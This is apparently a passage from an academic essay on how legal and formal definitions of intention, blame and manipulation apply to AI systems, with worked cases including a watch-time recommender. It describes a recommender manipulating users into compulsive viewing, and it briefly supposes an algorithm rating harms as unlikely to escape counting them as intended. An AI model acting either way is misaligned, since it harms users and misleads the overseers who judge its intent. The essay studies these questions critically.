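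Whether the owner obliquely intends a harm also depends on how the harm is described. Ashton's variable *D* is 1 only if all the passengers and crew die. Suppose that 200 people are on board and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of surviving the explosion. Almost certainly, some will die and some will live. With *C* at 0.95, the owner does not obliquely intend that everyone die, nor that any particular person die, since each person's probability of dying is only 0.9. He obliquely intends that at least one person die, but only if the modeler has included a variable for that. The simplest remedy is to let *e* be any combination of outcomes joined by "and", "or" and "not", as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do when they measure blameworthiness.

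Counting near-certain side effects as intended also requires someone to supply their probabilities. Ashton observes that an algorithm's predictions may be open to inspection, unlike a defendant's thoughts. One difficulty he sees is that an algorithm might learn to rate a harm as unlikely so that it doesn't count as intended. Criminal law partly addresses this, since courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

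The other difficulty is that some algorithms make no such predictions. A model-free agent learns by trial and error which actions tend to bring reward, but not what those actions will do to the world. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* concedes that applying the idea of belief to such an agent may be a stretch. The agent therefore has no estimate of its own to compare with *C*. An investigator could use the true probability instead, but that would test what the agent should have foreseen, which is closer to negligence than to oblique intent.

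### Later formal proposals

Most later definitions still cover only direct intent. Ward and colleagues check their definition against several of Ashton's requirements, but they mention indirect intent only as an alternative to what they define. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* keeps the minimality condition and classifies undesirable effects as unintended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition from Ward and colleagues to the design of an algorithm, so an outcome is intended if it is the reason for building the algorithm that way. Under all three, the owner would not count as intending the deaths.

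Legal writers have made more use of oblique intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) presents it as a way to hold an AI system's developers criminally liable without asking courts to find intent in the system itself. Intent then depends on the probability of harm from the developers' standpoint. In the example of the program with a 0.5 percent risk, a developer who expected thousands of runs would be almost certain that someone would die, even though the risk on any one run was small.

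One formal approach counts some side effects as intended without giving them a separate category. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) uses an intention-quotient, which measures how close an agent's policy is to the best policy for reaching a given set of states. Two adjustable thresholds determine when a quotient is evidence for or against intention. The method also measures the agent's scope of agency, the gap between what the best and worst policies could achieve. If that gap is small, the evidence is weak either way.

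If the bomb is reliable, planting it is the owner's best policy for reaching a state in which everyone on board is dead, and shopping is the worst. His quotient for the deaths and his scope of agency are therefore both as large as possible. This approach does not count the weather as intended, because none of his policies affects it. It does not count the passengers' survival as intended either, because planting the bomb is the worst policy for achieving that. The approach makes the comparison that Definition 5 lacks.

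But his quotient for the payout is the same, so the method can't distinguish what he wanted from what he merely accepted. The quotient also depends on which other bombs he could have used. If the unreliable bomb is the only one available, planting it is still his best policy for killing the passengers, although the scope of agency is only 0.015 and the evidence of intent is weak. If he could have bought a reliable bomb but chose the unreliable one because it was cheaper, his policy is far from the best, and his low quotient becomes evidence that he did not intend the deaths, and equally good evidence that he did not intend to collect the insurance.

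*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that develops the approach, suggests holding manufacturers to a higher standard if their agents cause harm intentionally than if they cause it negligently or by accident. If courts used this approach to measure intention, a manufacturer could face the higher standard for a side effect that its agent was not trying to produce. A manufacturer could also avoid that standard because its agent had pursued a harmful goal inefficiently.

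## A burning house and an indifferent chairman: whether certainty is enough

Fire traps a father in an attic with his two little girls. He concludes that they will all burn to death unless they jump, but the girls are too frightened to. He throws one to the crowd below and jumps with the other in his arms. The girl he threw dies of her injuries. According to the Law Commission, Lord Goff described this case in a House of Lords debate, and J. C. Smith discussed it in a 1990 article criticizing the draft criminal code's definition of intention.

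Lord Goff's father thinks serious injury is likely. Suppose instead that he is sure of it, and that the fall also has a 10 percent chance of killing the girl. If her death counts as −100 and a serious injury as −30, throwing her is worth −10 − 27 = −37 and keeping her in the attic is worth −100. By the counterfactual test, he intends her to survive, because he would have no reason to throw her if she were just as likely to survive in the attic. He does not intend her injury, because he would still have no reason to leave her in the fire if she were certain to be injured either way.

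But the injury is certain, so it exceeds any certainty threshold, and under Ashton's Definition 5 the father obliquely intends it. Requiring the action to cause the side effect improved the definition in the aircraft case, but it doesn't help here because the throw does cause the injury. In English law, an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder, so if the girl dies, her father had the required intention, even though he thought her death unlikely and threw her to prevent it.

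### Results the actor aims to avoid

Smith objected that the draft could treat a person as intending a result "that it was his purpose to avoid". The Law Commission agreed. Under one of the two models in its 2005 consultation paper, nobody is deemed to have intended a result that it was their "specific purpose to avoid".

This exception became necessary because the model accepts either kind of certainty. The 1993 formula, which is based on what would happen if the plan succeeded, already excluded the girl's death, since her father's plan was to save her. But it could not cover someone like Woollin, who had no further purpose. Suppose the attic window is so high that the fall has a 97 percent chance of killing the girl. Throwing her is worth −97.9, still slightly better than −100. With *C* at 0.95, her father obliquely intends her death unless there is an exception for results he is trying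 to avoid.

The exception works less well for the injury. The father throws the girl to save her from burning, not from broken bones. Ashton restates Smith's exception for algorithms and illustrates it with a father who knows that the fall will gravely injure his child. But this father is trying to prevent death and foresees injury, so the exception as worded does not cover the example. The Law Commission wanted its version to be able to exclude serious injury as well as death. That might work if "serious injury" covers both burns and fractures, but the father knows she will suffer one or the other, so it is hard to see how he could be acting to avoid serious injury.

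A modest extension would fix this by exempting any harm that an actor accepts to spare the same person a worse one. The exemption would cover the father, who accepts his daughter's fracture to save her from death. Applying it requires comparing harms, but only harms to one person, which is usually much easier than weighing one person's interests against another's.

Neither version excuses everyone with a good motive. The Law Commission tested its wording on *Yip Chiu-Cheung*, in which an undercover officer agreed to carry heroin out of Hong Kong to expose a drug ring. The officer still intended to carry the heroin, because he was trying to carry it, not avoid carrying it. Nor should the exception excuse an archer who, for a bet, shoots at an apple on a boy's head, knowing that he will almost certainly hit the boy. Although the archer may say he was doing his best to miss the boy, keeping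 the boy safe can't be his reason for shooting, because the boy would have been safe if he hadn't shot.

### Excluding the opposite of an intended outcome

Ashton's formal definition contains something close to Smith's exception. Under it, neither a directly intended outcome nor its negation counts as obliquely intended. The father intends his daughter to survive, so he does not obliquely intend her death, however high the window. This rule is easier to program than Smith's exception because it uses only the list of intended outcomes. It also gives the right answer for the archer. He does not intend the boy's safety, so hitting the boy is not the negation of any outcome he intends.

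The rule has the same gap, however, because injury is not the opposite of survival. The father still obliquely intends the injury if the model has separate variables for whether the girl lives and whether the fall injures her.

The result is stranger if we combine the two variables into one that records whether the girl ends up unharmed, injured or dead. The father intends to affect this variable, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he intends the best value that throwing her could produce. She can't land unharmed, so the best value is "injured", and he now *directly* intends her injury. This is less absurd than it sounds if we read it in Peet's way, as intending her to be injured rather than dead. But the label "directly intended injury" alone would give a court or a program a badly misleading account of what he did.

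### Necessity

Smith suggested that the best answer might be to leave the definition alone. On this view, men who throw little girls out of attics should be convicted of murder unless there is a very good reason not to convict them. Here the reason is that the father, although he intended to injure his daughter, was justified by necessity.

The Law Commission thought it wrong to make a jury find that he intended to kill her, even if it could then acquit him. It mentions a real case in which a worker on a burning oil rig jumped from a great height and survived. His training had taught him that the sea would be like concrete and that he would almost certainly die. Nobody would say that he intended to kill himself, and he needs no defense, since he harmed no one else. This is good evidence that Smith's exception corrects a mistake about intention rather than just letting sympathetic defendants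 off.

Necessity also has a practical weakness, because a defense helps only if the law provides it. Smith criticized the courts for failing to develop a necessity defense for such cases. The Law Commission's *Murder, Manslaughter and Infanticide* (2006) did not address necessity, and noted that duress was no defense to murder. The Law Commission plans to consult on defenses to homicide again in the summer of 2027. Meanwhile, the *Woollin* direction leaves an English jury free to decline to find that the father intended the result, whereas a program that checks plans against a threshold can do the same only if someone programs it to.

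Ashton's test of implicit aim, which depends on whether the agent had an alternative less likely to cause the result, shows how simply comparing alternatives can go wrong. Ashton applies it to a father and daughter trapped in a burning attic. If she has some chance of surviving the fall but none of surviving the fire, the definition requires him to throw her out. If he is too frightened to do so, he counts as directly intending her death, at least if failing to act counts as an action because he has a duty to protect her. That is much too harsh, because although he may have made the worse choice, he did not stay in the attic so that she would die.

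### Surgeons, doctors and conjoined twins

Ward and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot removes brain tumors. One patient has a low chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. The robot operates and the patient dies. The robot intended the patient's survival, because guaranteeing survival would make surgery pointless. It did not intend the death, because guaranteeing death would not make withholding surgery just as good. The same reasoning applies to a human surgeon.

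If the chance of death is 80 percent, a threshold of 0.95 gives the right answer without needing an exception. At 97 percent, the surgeon counts as obliquely intending the death. A robot barred from obliquely intending anyone's death would refuse to operate on the patients with the least to lose. If the ban also covered doing nothing, the robot would have no permitted option, because without surgery the patient is certain to die.

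Smith's exception and the rule about opposites both solve this, because the surgeon operates to prevent the death. Neither covers the incision, which is a means. If the skull were already open, the surgeon would not need to cut it, so the surgeon directly intends the wound. The Law Commission cites a remark in *Hyam* that a doctor who opens up a patient lacks the intent required for wounding. On the counterfactual test, that remark is mistaken. The doctor intends the wound, and the patient's consent or need justifies it.

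Other medical cases fall outside both exceptions. A doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it will almost certainly shorten the patient's life. She isn't giving morphine to keep the patient alive, so an earlier death is neither something she acts to avoid nor the opposite of what she intends. In *Re A*, surgeons proposed to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker twin, Mary, and probably save her sister Jodie. The exceptions don't cover this case either, because the purpose of the operation wasn't to prevent Mary's death.

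| Result | Chance | Threshold of 0.95 alone | With Smith's exception, or with opposites excluded | With a defense of necessity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The girl's injury | 100% | Intended | Intended | Intended but justified |
| The girl's death, high window | 97% | Intended | Not intended | Intended but justified |
| The patient's death, risky surgery | 80% | Not intended | Not intended | No defense needed |
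| The patient's death, desperate surgery | 97% | Intended | Not intended | Intended but justified |
| An earlier death from morphine | Almost 100% | Intended | Intended | Intended but justified |
| Mary's death | 100% | Intended | Intended | Intended but justified |

Necessity, or a similar justification, is the only fix that works in every row. The verdict in Mary's case is the most disputed because it involves weighing one child's life against another's.

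English law has not settled why a doctor is excused when relieving pain also shortens the patient's life. In the 1957 trial of Dr. Adams, Mr Justice Devlin told the jury that doctors had no special defense, but that they could do what was proper and necessary to relieve pain even if it incidentally shortened life. As a matter of common sense, he said, the illness would be the cause of death. Others have used the doctrine of double effect to argue that the doctor does not intend the death. The Law Commission preferred the analysis of the medical lawyers Ian Kennedy and Andrew Grubb, who say that the doctor both intends and causes the death but that the law permits it. This is the most candid account if "intends" includes foreseen certainties.

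The legal philosopher John Finnis avoids saying that the doctor intends the death by limiting intention to ends and means. He defines murder as either killing intentionally in this sense or doing, without lawful justification or excuse, something one is sure will kill. Under this definition, the man who bombs his own aircraft is a murderer and the father in the attic isn't, and neither verdict requires a broader meaning of "intended".

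### The chairman's two programs

The father cares a great deal about the harm he foresees. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment about a man who doesn't care at all. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories each. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain behavior, describes both stories.

In one story, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment. The company starts the program, which harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the program helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either. Eighty-two percent of the people who read the first story said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment,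 but only 23 percent of those who read the second said that he intentionally helped it.

Both of the main formal definitions treat the harm and help cases alike. Suppose the profits are worth 10 to the chairman and the environment is worth nothing. He would still start the program if the harm or the help were guaranteed anyway, so by the counterfactual test he intends neither. Both effects are certain, so under Definition 5 he obliquely intends both. Most of Knobe's respondents said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but did not help it intentionally.

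The result has held up well. Knobe found a similar difference in a second story, about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill and doesn't care whether this takes them into or out of the enemy's line of fire. Many Labs 2 was a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known studies. Its 2018 report included a test of the chairman story on about 8,000 people, which found a difference at least as large as the original.

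People also rate harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones across many stories. Lawrence Ngo and colleagues had 283 people rate, from 0 to 10, how intentional various harmful and helpful side effects were. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) reports the averages as 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help. The average for help is close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that people did not firmly regard the helpful effects as unintentional.

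Individuals differ too. In a 2007 study, Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski gave the same people both chairman stories. Roughly a third called both effects intentional, a third called neither intentional, and the rest made Knobe's distinction. Some people seem to judge by whether the chairman knew the effect would happen, and others by whether he was trying to bring it about.

Raimondi and colleagues gave 80 of these stories to language models from three families, using versions from before and after the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned models rated harmful effects as clearly more intentional than helpful ones, while the earlier versions rated the two almost the same. The study has a human baseline and a good range of stories, but it used only one wording of the question and mostly small models. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may also give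 similar ratings to everything because it handles the task poorly, so the result does not establish that fine-tuning introduced a moral bias. It is still a reason to be cautious about using a language model to judge whether another system's side effects were intentional, since its answer may depend partly on how bad they were.

### Why harm seems more intentional

One explanation is that people say "intentionally" to express blame. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued in 2004 that answering "no" about the harm would sound like an excuse for the chairman, so people say "yes" even if their concept of intentional action does not cover his case. People are willing to deny him credit for the help, so they can answer "no" there. A related explanation is that anger at the chairman distorts people's judgment. Liane Young and colleagues found the usual difference between the harm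 and help cases even in patients whose brain damage had blunted their emotional responses. This counts against the anger explanation but not against Adams and Steadman's.

Another explanation concerns norms. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologists Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo hold that people's judgments of intention depend on whether the chairman conforms to a norm or breaks one, whether or not the norm is moral. Someone who breaks a norm has a reason to stop and goes ahead anyway, which reveals more about his attitudes than conforming to one would. A later result of Knobe's fits this theory well. Most people said that an indifferent businessman whose program would violate a racial law in Nazi Germany violated the law intentionally, although they presumably thought the violation was good.

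Tadeg Quillien and Tamsin German's explanation is closer to the formal definitions. In their 2021 paper *A Simple Definition of 'Intentionally'*, they propose that an agent brings about an effect intentionally to the extent that the effect was caused by how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. Indifference can be such a cause, because people judging causes tend to imagine replacing something abnormal with something normal, and a complete lack of concern for the environment is abnormal.

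To apply their idea to the numbers, suppose an ordinary person would value the harm at −15 and the help at 15. If the chairman had ordinary concern, the harmful program would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 to him and he would reject it, so the harm depends on his not caring. The helpful program would be worth 10 + 15 = 25 and he would still start it. He would reject it only if he strongly wanted the environment *not* to improve, which is a much less natural alternative.

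Quillien and German also tested their theory against others. They found that people's judgments of whether an effect was intentional closely followed their judgments of whether the agent's attitude had caused it, even when the causal structure was unusual. Breaking a norm affected the judgments more in some causal structures than in others, as their theory predicts. This pattern supports the theory more strongly than another demonstration of the original effect would, because an account based only on blame or norms doesn't obviously predict it.

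### "Intentionally" and "intended"

The chairman is a counterexample to the counterfactual test only if harming the environment intentionally means intending to harm it. Knobe's later experiments, which Peet cites, suggest that it doesn't, and Duff and Bratman distinguish the two for independent reasons. So the test can classify the harm as a side effect without contradicting the 82 percent.

Lawyers can't rely on this distinction as easily. The Law Commission's drafts define acting "intentionally", while the *Woollin* direction sets out when jurors may find an "intention". If jurors treat the two words as equivalent, they may find intention more often when an indifferent defendant caused a harm that was certain to follow than when the certain result was a benefit. This is probably harmless in murder cases, where the result is always a death. It is more of a problem when jurors disagree about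 whether the result was bad.

### What the definition should look at

The father's case shows that a definition based only on certainty is too broad. The definition must also take into account why the agent acted. The rule about opposites does this simply, and a formal definition of oblique intent should include it. But the cases of the girl's injury, the morphine and Mary's death would still depend on a defense, and someone has to specify what would count as one.

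The chairman's case is a poor reason to define intended outcomes partly by whether they are good or bad, because other people's disapproval of a result doesn't change an agent's reasons for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate measures already account for much of the difference in how people judge the two chairmen. Praiseworthiness requires intention but blameworthiness doesn't, so the chairman can be blameworthy for harm he didn't intend but gets no credit for help he didn't intend.

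Quillien and German's idea may be more useful as a condition on *oblique* intent. A near-certain harm would count as obliquely intended only if the agent would have acted differently with ordinary concern for the people affected. The father would still throw his daughter, the surgeon would still operate and the doctor would still give morphine. But the man who put a bomb on his own plane valued the deaths of everyone on board at only −20, and with ordinary concern for them he would not have planted it. Ashton describes a similar idea from the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, who hold that behavior is criminally culpable if it shows insufficient regard for legally protected interests.

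This condition would replace the list of exceptions with one comparison, but it requires a standard of ordinary concern. Strategic Bomber's critics and defenders disagree about that standard when they dispute how much weight he should have given the children next to the munitions plant. The condition would also still need the threshold. Without it, many reckless acts would count as obliquely intended, because ordinary concern would stop most people from taking even a 1.5 percent risk of destroying a full aircraft.

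The comparison is at least easy to run on software with an explicit utility function. A developer can increase the weight on a harm to whatever level a court or regulator considers ordinary and see whether the program still chooses the same action. If it chooses differently, the original weight was too low, and the person who set it may be responsible for that.

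## A recommender system that harms its users

A recommender system rewarded only for watch time gives no weight to any harm it does. Ward and colleagues describe a simple example, adapted from a paper by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Each user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the system has access to this preference. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch the genre they like and anything addictive. The system receives a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

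Two policies always get people to watch. The system can match each user's taste, which Ward and colleagues call the helpful policy, or show everyone addictive content, which they call the manipulative policy. Each gives the system a utility of 1. Suppose the system follows the manipulative policy.

Their model has no variable for harm, so we add one called compulsion, which is 1 if the user can no longer easily stop watching and 0 otherwise. We assume that addictive content always causes compulsion and that nothing else does.

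### By-product or means

People may watch the addictive shows because they are gripping, and develop the compulsion as a by-product, or the shows may be mediocre and people watch only because they can't stop. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example close to the second case, in which a recommender nudges people into a long video series and they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in.

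To apply the counterfactual test, we need a reference policy, and a simple one is to always show comedy. This policy keeps the comedy fans and loses the drama fans, so it is worth 0.5. The table shows what it would be worth if various outcomes were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value if compulsion is a by-product | Value if compulsion makes people watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
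| Drama fans watch | 1 | 1 |
| Drama fans become compulsive | 0.5 | 1 |
| Comedy fans become compulsive | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The addictive policy is worth 1, so under Definition 6, which we used for the garage fire, the system intentionally causes drama fans to watch in both versions. It intentionally causes their compulsion only in the second, where the compulsion is a means. We could have ruled out intended compulsion in the first version without any numbers, because no path leads from compulsion to the system's utility.

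Oddly, in the last row the system makes comedy fans compulsive too but doesn't intend to, because they would have watched the comedy anyway. If the reference set also contains the policy of always showing drama, the system intends their compulsion as well, provided people watch because they are compulsive.

Whether compulsion is a by-product or a means can depend on how far ahead the system's rewards extend. A compulsion that sets in after tonight's viewing can't affect the reward if only tonight's viewing counts, but if the whole month counts, it increases the reward by bringing the user back tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can't addict anyone in a single step, but one optimizing over many steps could. They also observed in 2023 that several large platforms seemed to be considering a move to long-term measures of success, partly to reduce clickbait. After such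 a move, compulsion that previously had no effect on a system's reward could increase it.

A system with short-term rewards isn't necessarily safe either. Engineers retrain and adjust it, and they may keep whichever version brings in the most money over a year. This process can favor versions that cause compulsive use, even if no version plans for it and no engineer wants it.

The same ambiguity arises for music. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of a recommender that detects a bad breakup and prolongs the listener's sadness with breakup songs, which can increase engagement. An outsider can't tell from the playlist alone whether the prolonged sadness is a means or a side effect. It is a means if the system picks the songs because sad people listen for longer, and a side effect if the system only matches songs to moods.

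### When a harmless policy pays just as well

The helpful policy is already worth 1 with nothing guaranteed. If the addictive policy is compared with it instead, every guarantee is superfluous and the minimality condition excludes it, so the system intends nothing. It does not intend the compulsion, even if compulsion is the only reason people watch, or even intend them to watch.

Adding the helpful policy to a reference set that already contains "always show comedy" has the same effect, because one alternative that does equally well is enough. Ward and colleagues say that when the system shows addictive content, it intentionally causes the user to watch. By their definition, this is true only if the reference set leaves out the helpful policy they describe in the same example.

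The result makes some sense if intention depends on a contrast, as Peet argues. The system has a reason to addict people rather than bore them, but no reason to addict them rather than help them, since it gains as much either way. The result is harder to accept when the question is simply whether the system addicted its users on purpose. The answer is "no" because the system could have avoided the harm at no loss to itself, and that ought to count against the system.

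Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner advise sometimes including the socially approved action in the reference set, but this makes matters worse here. Including that action exposed the rescuer's intention to save the new shoes, but for the recommender the approved action is presumably the helpful policy, and including it hides an intention that the other comparison exposed.

An exact tie is unlikely in practice. Suppose the system misjudges people's tastes 2 percent of the time, so the helpful policy is worth 0.98. Guaranteeing that the misjudged users watch would raise that value to 1, so the system intends them to watch. If compulsion is what makes people watch, the system also intends their compulsion. But it does not intend the compulsion of the other 98 percent, whom it treats the same way. It seems best to report the verdict for each alternative separately rather than let one decide for the whole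 set.

### Blame without intention

Someone who wants to hold the system's operator responsible could argue that there is no need to settle first whether the harm was intended, because the degree of blameworthiness, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it, does not depend on intention.

Write *a* for the action, *a′* for an alternative and φ for the bad outcome. The first ingredient is how much likelier the action made the outcome:

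δ = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a′*))

The second is a reduction for cost. Let *c*(*a*) be the expected cost of an action in effort, danger and the like. The modeler chooses a number *N* that is larger than the cost of any alternative. The degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is then:

δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

The overall degree is the highest figure for any alternative. The larger *N* is, the less an expensive alternative excuses the agent.

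Suppose that 30 percent of users are harmed under the addictive policy and 5 percent under the helpful one, and that the two cost the same to run. The fraction is 1, so the degree of blameworthiness for harm to a given user is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If the helpful policy cost 2 more and *N* were 10, the degree would be 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Closing the service might reduce the harm to zero but cost 8 more. That alternative gives 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the overall degree would still be 0.2.

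The helpful policy removes the intention but accounts for all of the blame. With *N* held fixed, adding an alternative can never lower the degree of blameworthiness, because the formula takes the maximum over the alternatives. Anyone who gets to choose the alternatives will therefore find blameworthiness much harder to manipulate than intention.

The cost term is easier to abuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that what counts as a cost depends partly on the modeler. If addictive content earned more money, the company might want to count the lost revenue as a cost of the helpful policy. It shouldn't be able to, because the same reasoning would let Louis count as a cost the inheritance he would have lost by leaving his bomb at home.

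The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with a heart condition. They would judge him by the probability he would have had if he had read it. A company that never studied what its recommender does to people would likewise be judged by the probabilities it would have had if it had done so. Those probabilities would also work for a recommender that makes no predictions of its own.

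Competition is more of a problem. Suppose users who don't get addictive content from this company would get it from a rival, so that 28 percent would be harmed even under the helpful policy. The company's degree of blameworthiness then drops to 0.02. If every company reasons this way, each is almost blameless and the users are as badly off as before. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same difficulty with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest also judging the group as a single agent that could have acted differently, but leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. The recommender companies, judged as a group, would again have a degree of blameworthiness of about 0.25.

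### One user in a hundred thousand

Most serious harms from a recommender occur at rates far below 30 percent, but small risks add up across users as they do across repeated runs of a program. Suppose the addictive policy gives each user an independent one-in-100,000 chance of suffering a breakdown. With a million users, we should expect ten breakdowns, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995 percent.

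So if the action is running the policy for everyone and the certainty threshold is 0.95, Ashton's Definition 5 implies that the system obliquely intends that someone will break down, but not that any particular person will.

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons, in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), would object to treating this like ordinary knowledge of harm. He distinguishes knowing that an activity will hurt someone from knowing that it will hurt a particular individual, and argues that acting with the first kind of knowledge is usually much less culpable. He is surely right about many activities. A firm that builds enough tall buildings can be confident that some of its workers will get hurt, but few people would say it hurts them intentionally.

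Not knowing who the victim will be can't be the whole explanation, though. A man who hides one poisoned sweet in a batch of a million doesn't know who will eat it, and each buyer's risk is only one in a million, but he is still a murderer if someone dies. A better explanation comes from asking what the poisoner, the builder and the recommender's operator would each do if they had ordinary concern for the people at risk. The poisoner would not have put the sweet in the batch. The builder would take precautions and go on building. The operator would switch to the helpful policy, because it is safer and just as profitable.

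Suppose the helpful policy halves the risk to one in 200,000, and anyone who breaks down under it would also have broken down under the addictive policy. We would then expect five people to break down under the addictive policy who would have been fine under the helpful one. The chance of at least one such person is 99.3 percent, still above the threshold. An operator who runs the addictive policy knowing this seems to obliquely intend some avoidable harm. The same can't be said of the breakdowns that would have happened under either policy, unless the operator ought to have closed the service.

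At this scale, blameworthiness also varies strangely with the outcome we ask about. The table gives the figures for a million users, with equal costs and the helpful policy as the alternative.

| Outcome | Chance under the addictive policy | Chance under the helpful policy | Degree of blameworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A particular user breaks down | 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.000005 |
| At least one user breaks down | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.007 |
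| At least eight users break down | 78% | 13% | 0.65 |

The operator bears almost no blame for someone breaking down, because someone almost certainly would have anyway. Its degree of blame for at least eight breakdowns is nearly a hundred times higher. All three figures follow correctly from the formula, but a company would prefer to discuss the first two. The expected number of additional victims, five, is more informative than any of them and doesn't depend on how we describe the outcome.

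### Four features of manipulation

Many people would say the addictive recommender manipulates its users. Carroll and colleagues wanted an account of manipulation that covers systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone. They distinguish four features a definition might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues find incentives using the same kind of path through a diagram that Ward and colleagues later used for intention. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because training might never produce the behavior, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

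Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behavior affects some objective. Without this requirement, a definition would attribute intent to a system that showed someone harmful content only once, while trying things at random. But they concede that there is no agreed way to measure intent, or to say how much of it manipulation requires. Ward and colleagues offer their definition partly to make talk about intent precise. It does this, but it also implies that their "manipulative" policy intends nothing when the alternative is the helpful policy.

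The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, has a more promising suggestion. She holds that a human can manipulate without intending to, by pursuing some aim while being reckless about how to achieve it. This fits a system that pursues watch time and is indifferent between helping people and hooking them. The exact tie no longer matters, because the indifference makes the system reckless.

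Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, is central to many definitions of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that is hidden from them. This is too broad for the recommender, because if users don't know that the system is pursuing watch time, the helpful policy also steers them toward a hidden objective. The definition may also be too narrow, since many people know that an app has hooked them and open it anyway. Similarly, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman argue in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that a guilt trip can be manipulative without being hidden.

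Harm raises a separate difficulty because it depends on what the user is compared with. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the baseline should be random recommendations, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. This is the problem of the reference policy again, but from the user's side. They suggest partly avoiding it by asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month. If someone says five hours and then spends forty, that is decent evidence of compulsion, but companies have an incentive not to ask.

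Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation, to avoid having to judge whether it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include software that chooses the order of math exercises to help students learn, which is useful only because it changes what students believe.

### Removing the incentive

The distinction between a means and a by-product also affects which remedies work. Carroll and colleagues describe a technique that hides an incentive by having the system choose as if its outputs did not influence some part of the user's state. Suppose the recommender calculates its rewards as if nobody ever became compulsive. If compulsion is what makes people watch, addictive content now appears to be worth 0, so the system switches to the helpful policy. If compulsion is only a by-product, addictive content still appears to be worth 1, so the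 system does not switch.

So the technique removes harmful means but not harmful side effects. A penalty for compulsion works in both cases. In this example even a tiny penalty is enough, because the helpful policy already does as well as the harmful one. In practice, addictive content is probably more profitable, so the penalty would have to exceed the difference in profit, and someone would have to measure compulsion to apply it.

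### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative systems outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
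- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that those people would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the distortion and the harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

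The words "or the effect" mean that a distortion can be a side effect, and the Commission confirms that no one has to intend the harm. The difficult word is "purposefully", which applies to the technique. In 2023, before the Act was final, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman connected this word with Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent, which would separate deliberate from incidental manipulation.

The Commission takes a broader view. It describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so. It says the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, and cites Carroll and colleagues to show that a system can learn manipulation from its training data. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban, but only if the provider has taken appropriate preventive and mitigating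 measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

The Commission also departs from definitions based on covertness. It says the ban can apply even when people are aware of an attempt to influence them, if they can't control or resist its effect, which fairly describes compulsion. But the Commission wants the ban interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the distortion has to go beyond lawful persuasion.

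Other laws differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent, but courts still treat it as important evidence.

If the recommender gets people to watch through compulsion, and the harm is significant, the system probably violates the ban. It uses a psychological weakness to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't, and it doesn't matter that nobody at the company wanted this. The harm's rarity may not be a defense either. A breakdown that strikes one user in 100,000 is unlikely for any particular person, but the ban also covers systems whose techniques actually cause significant harm.

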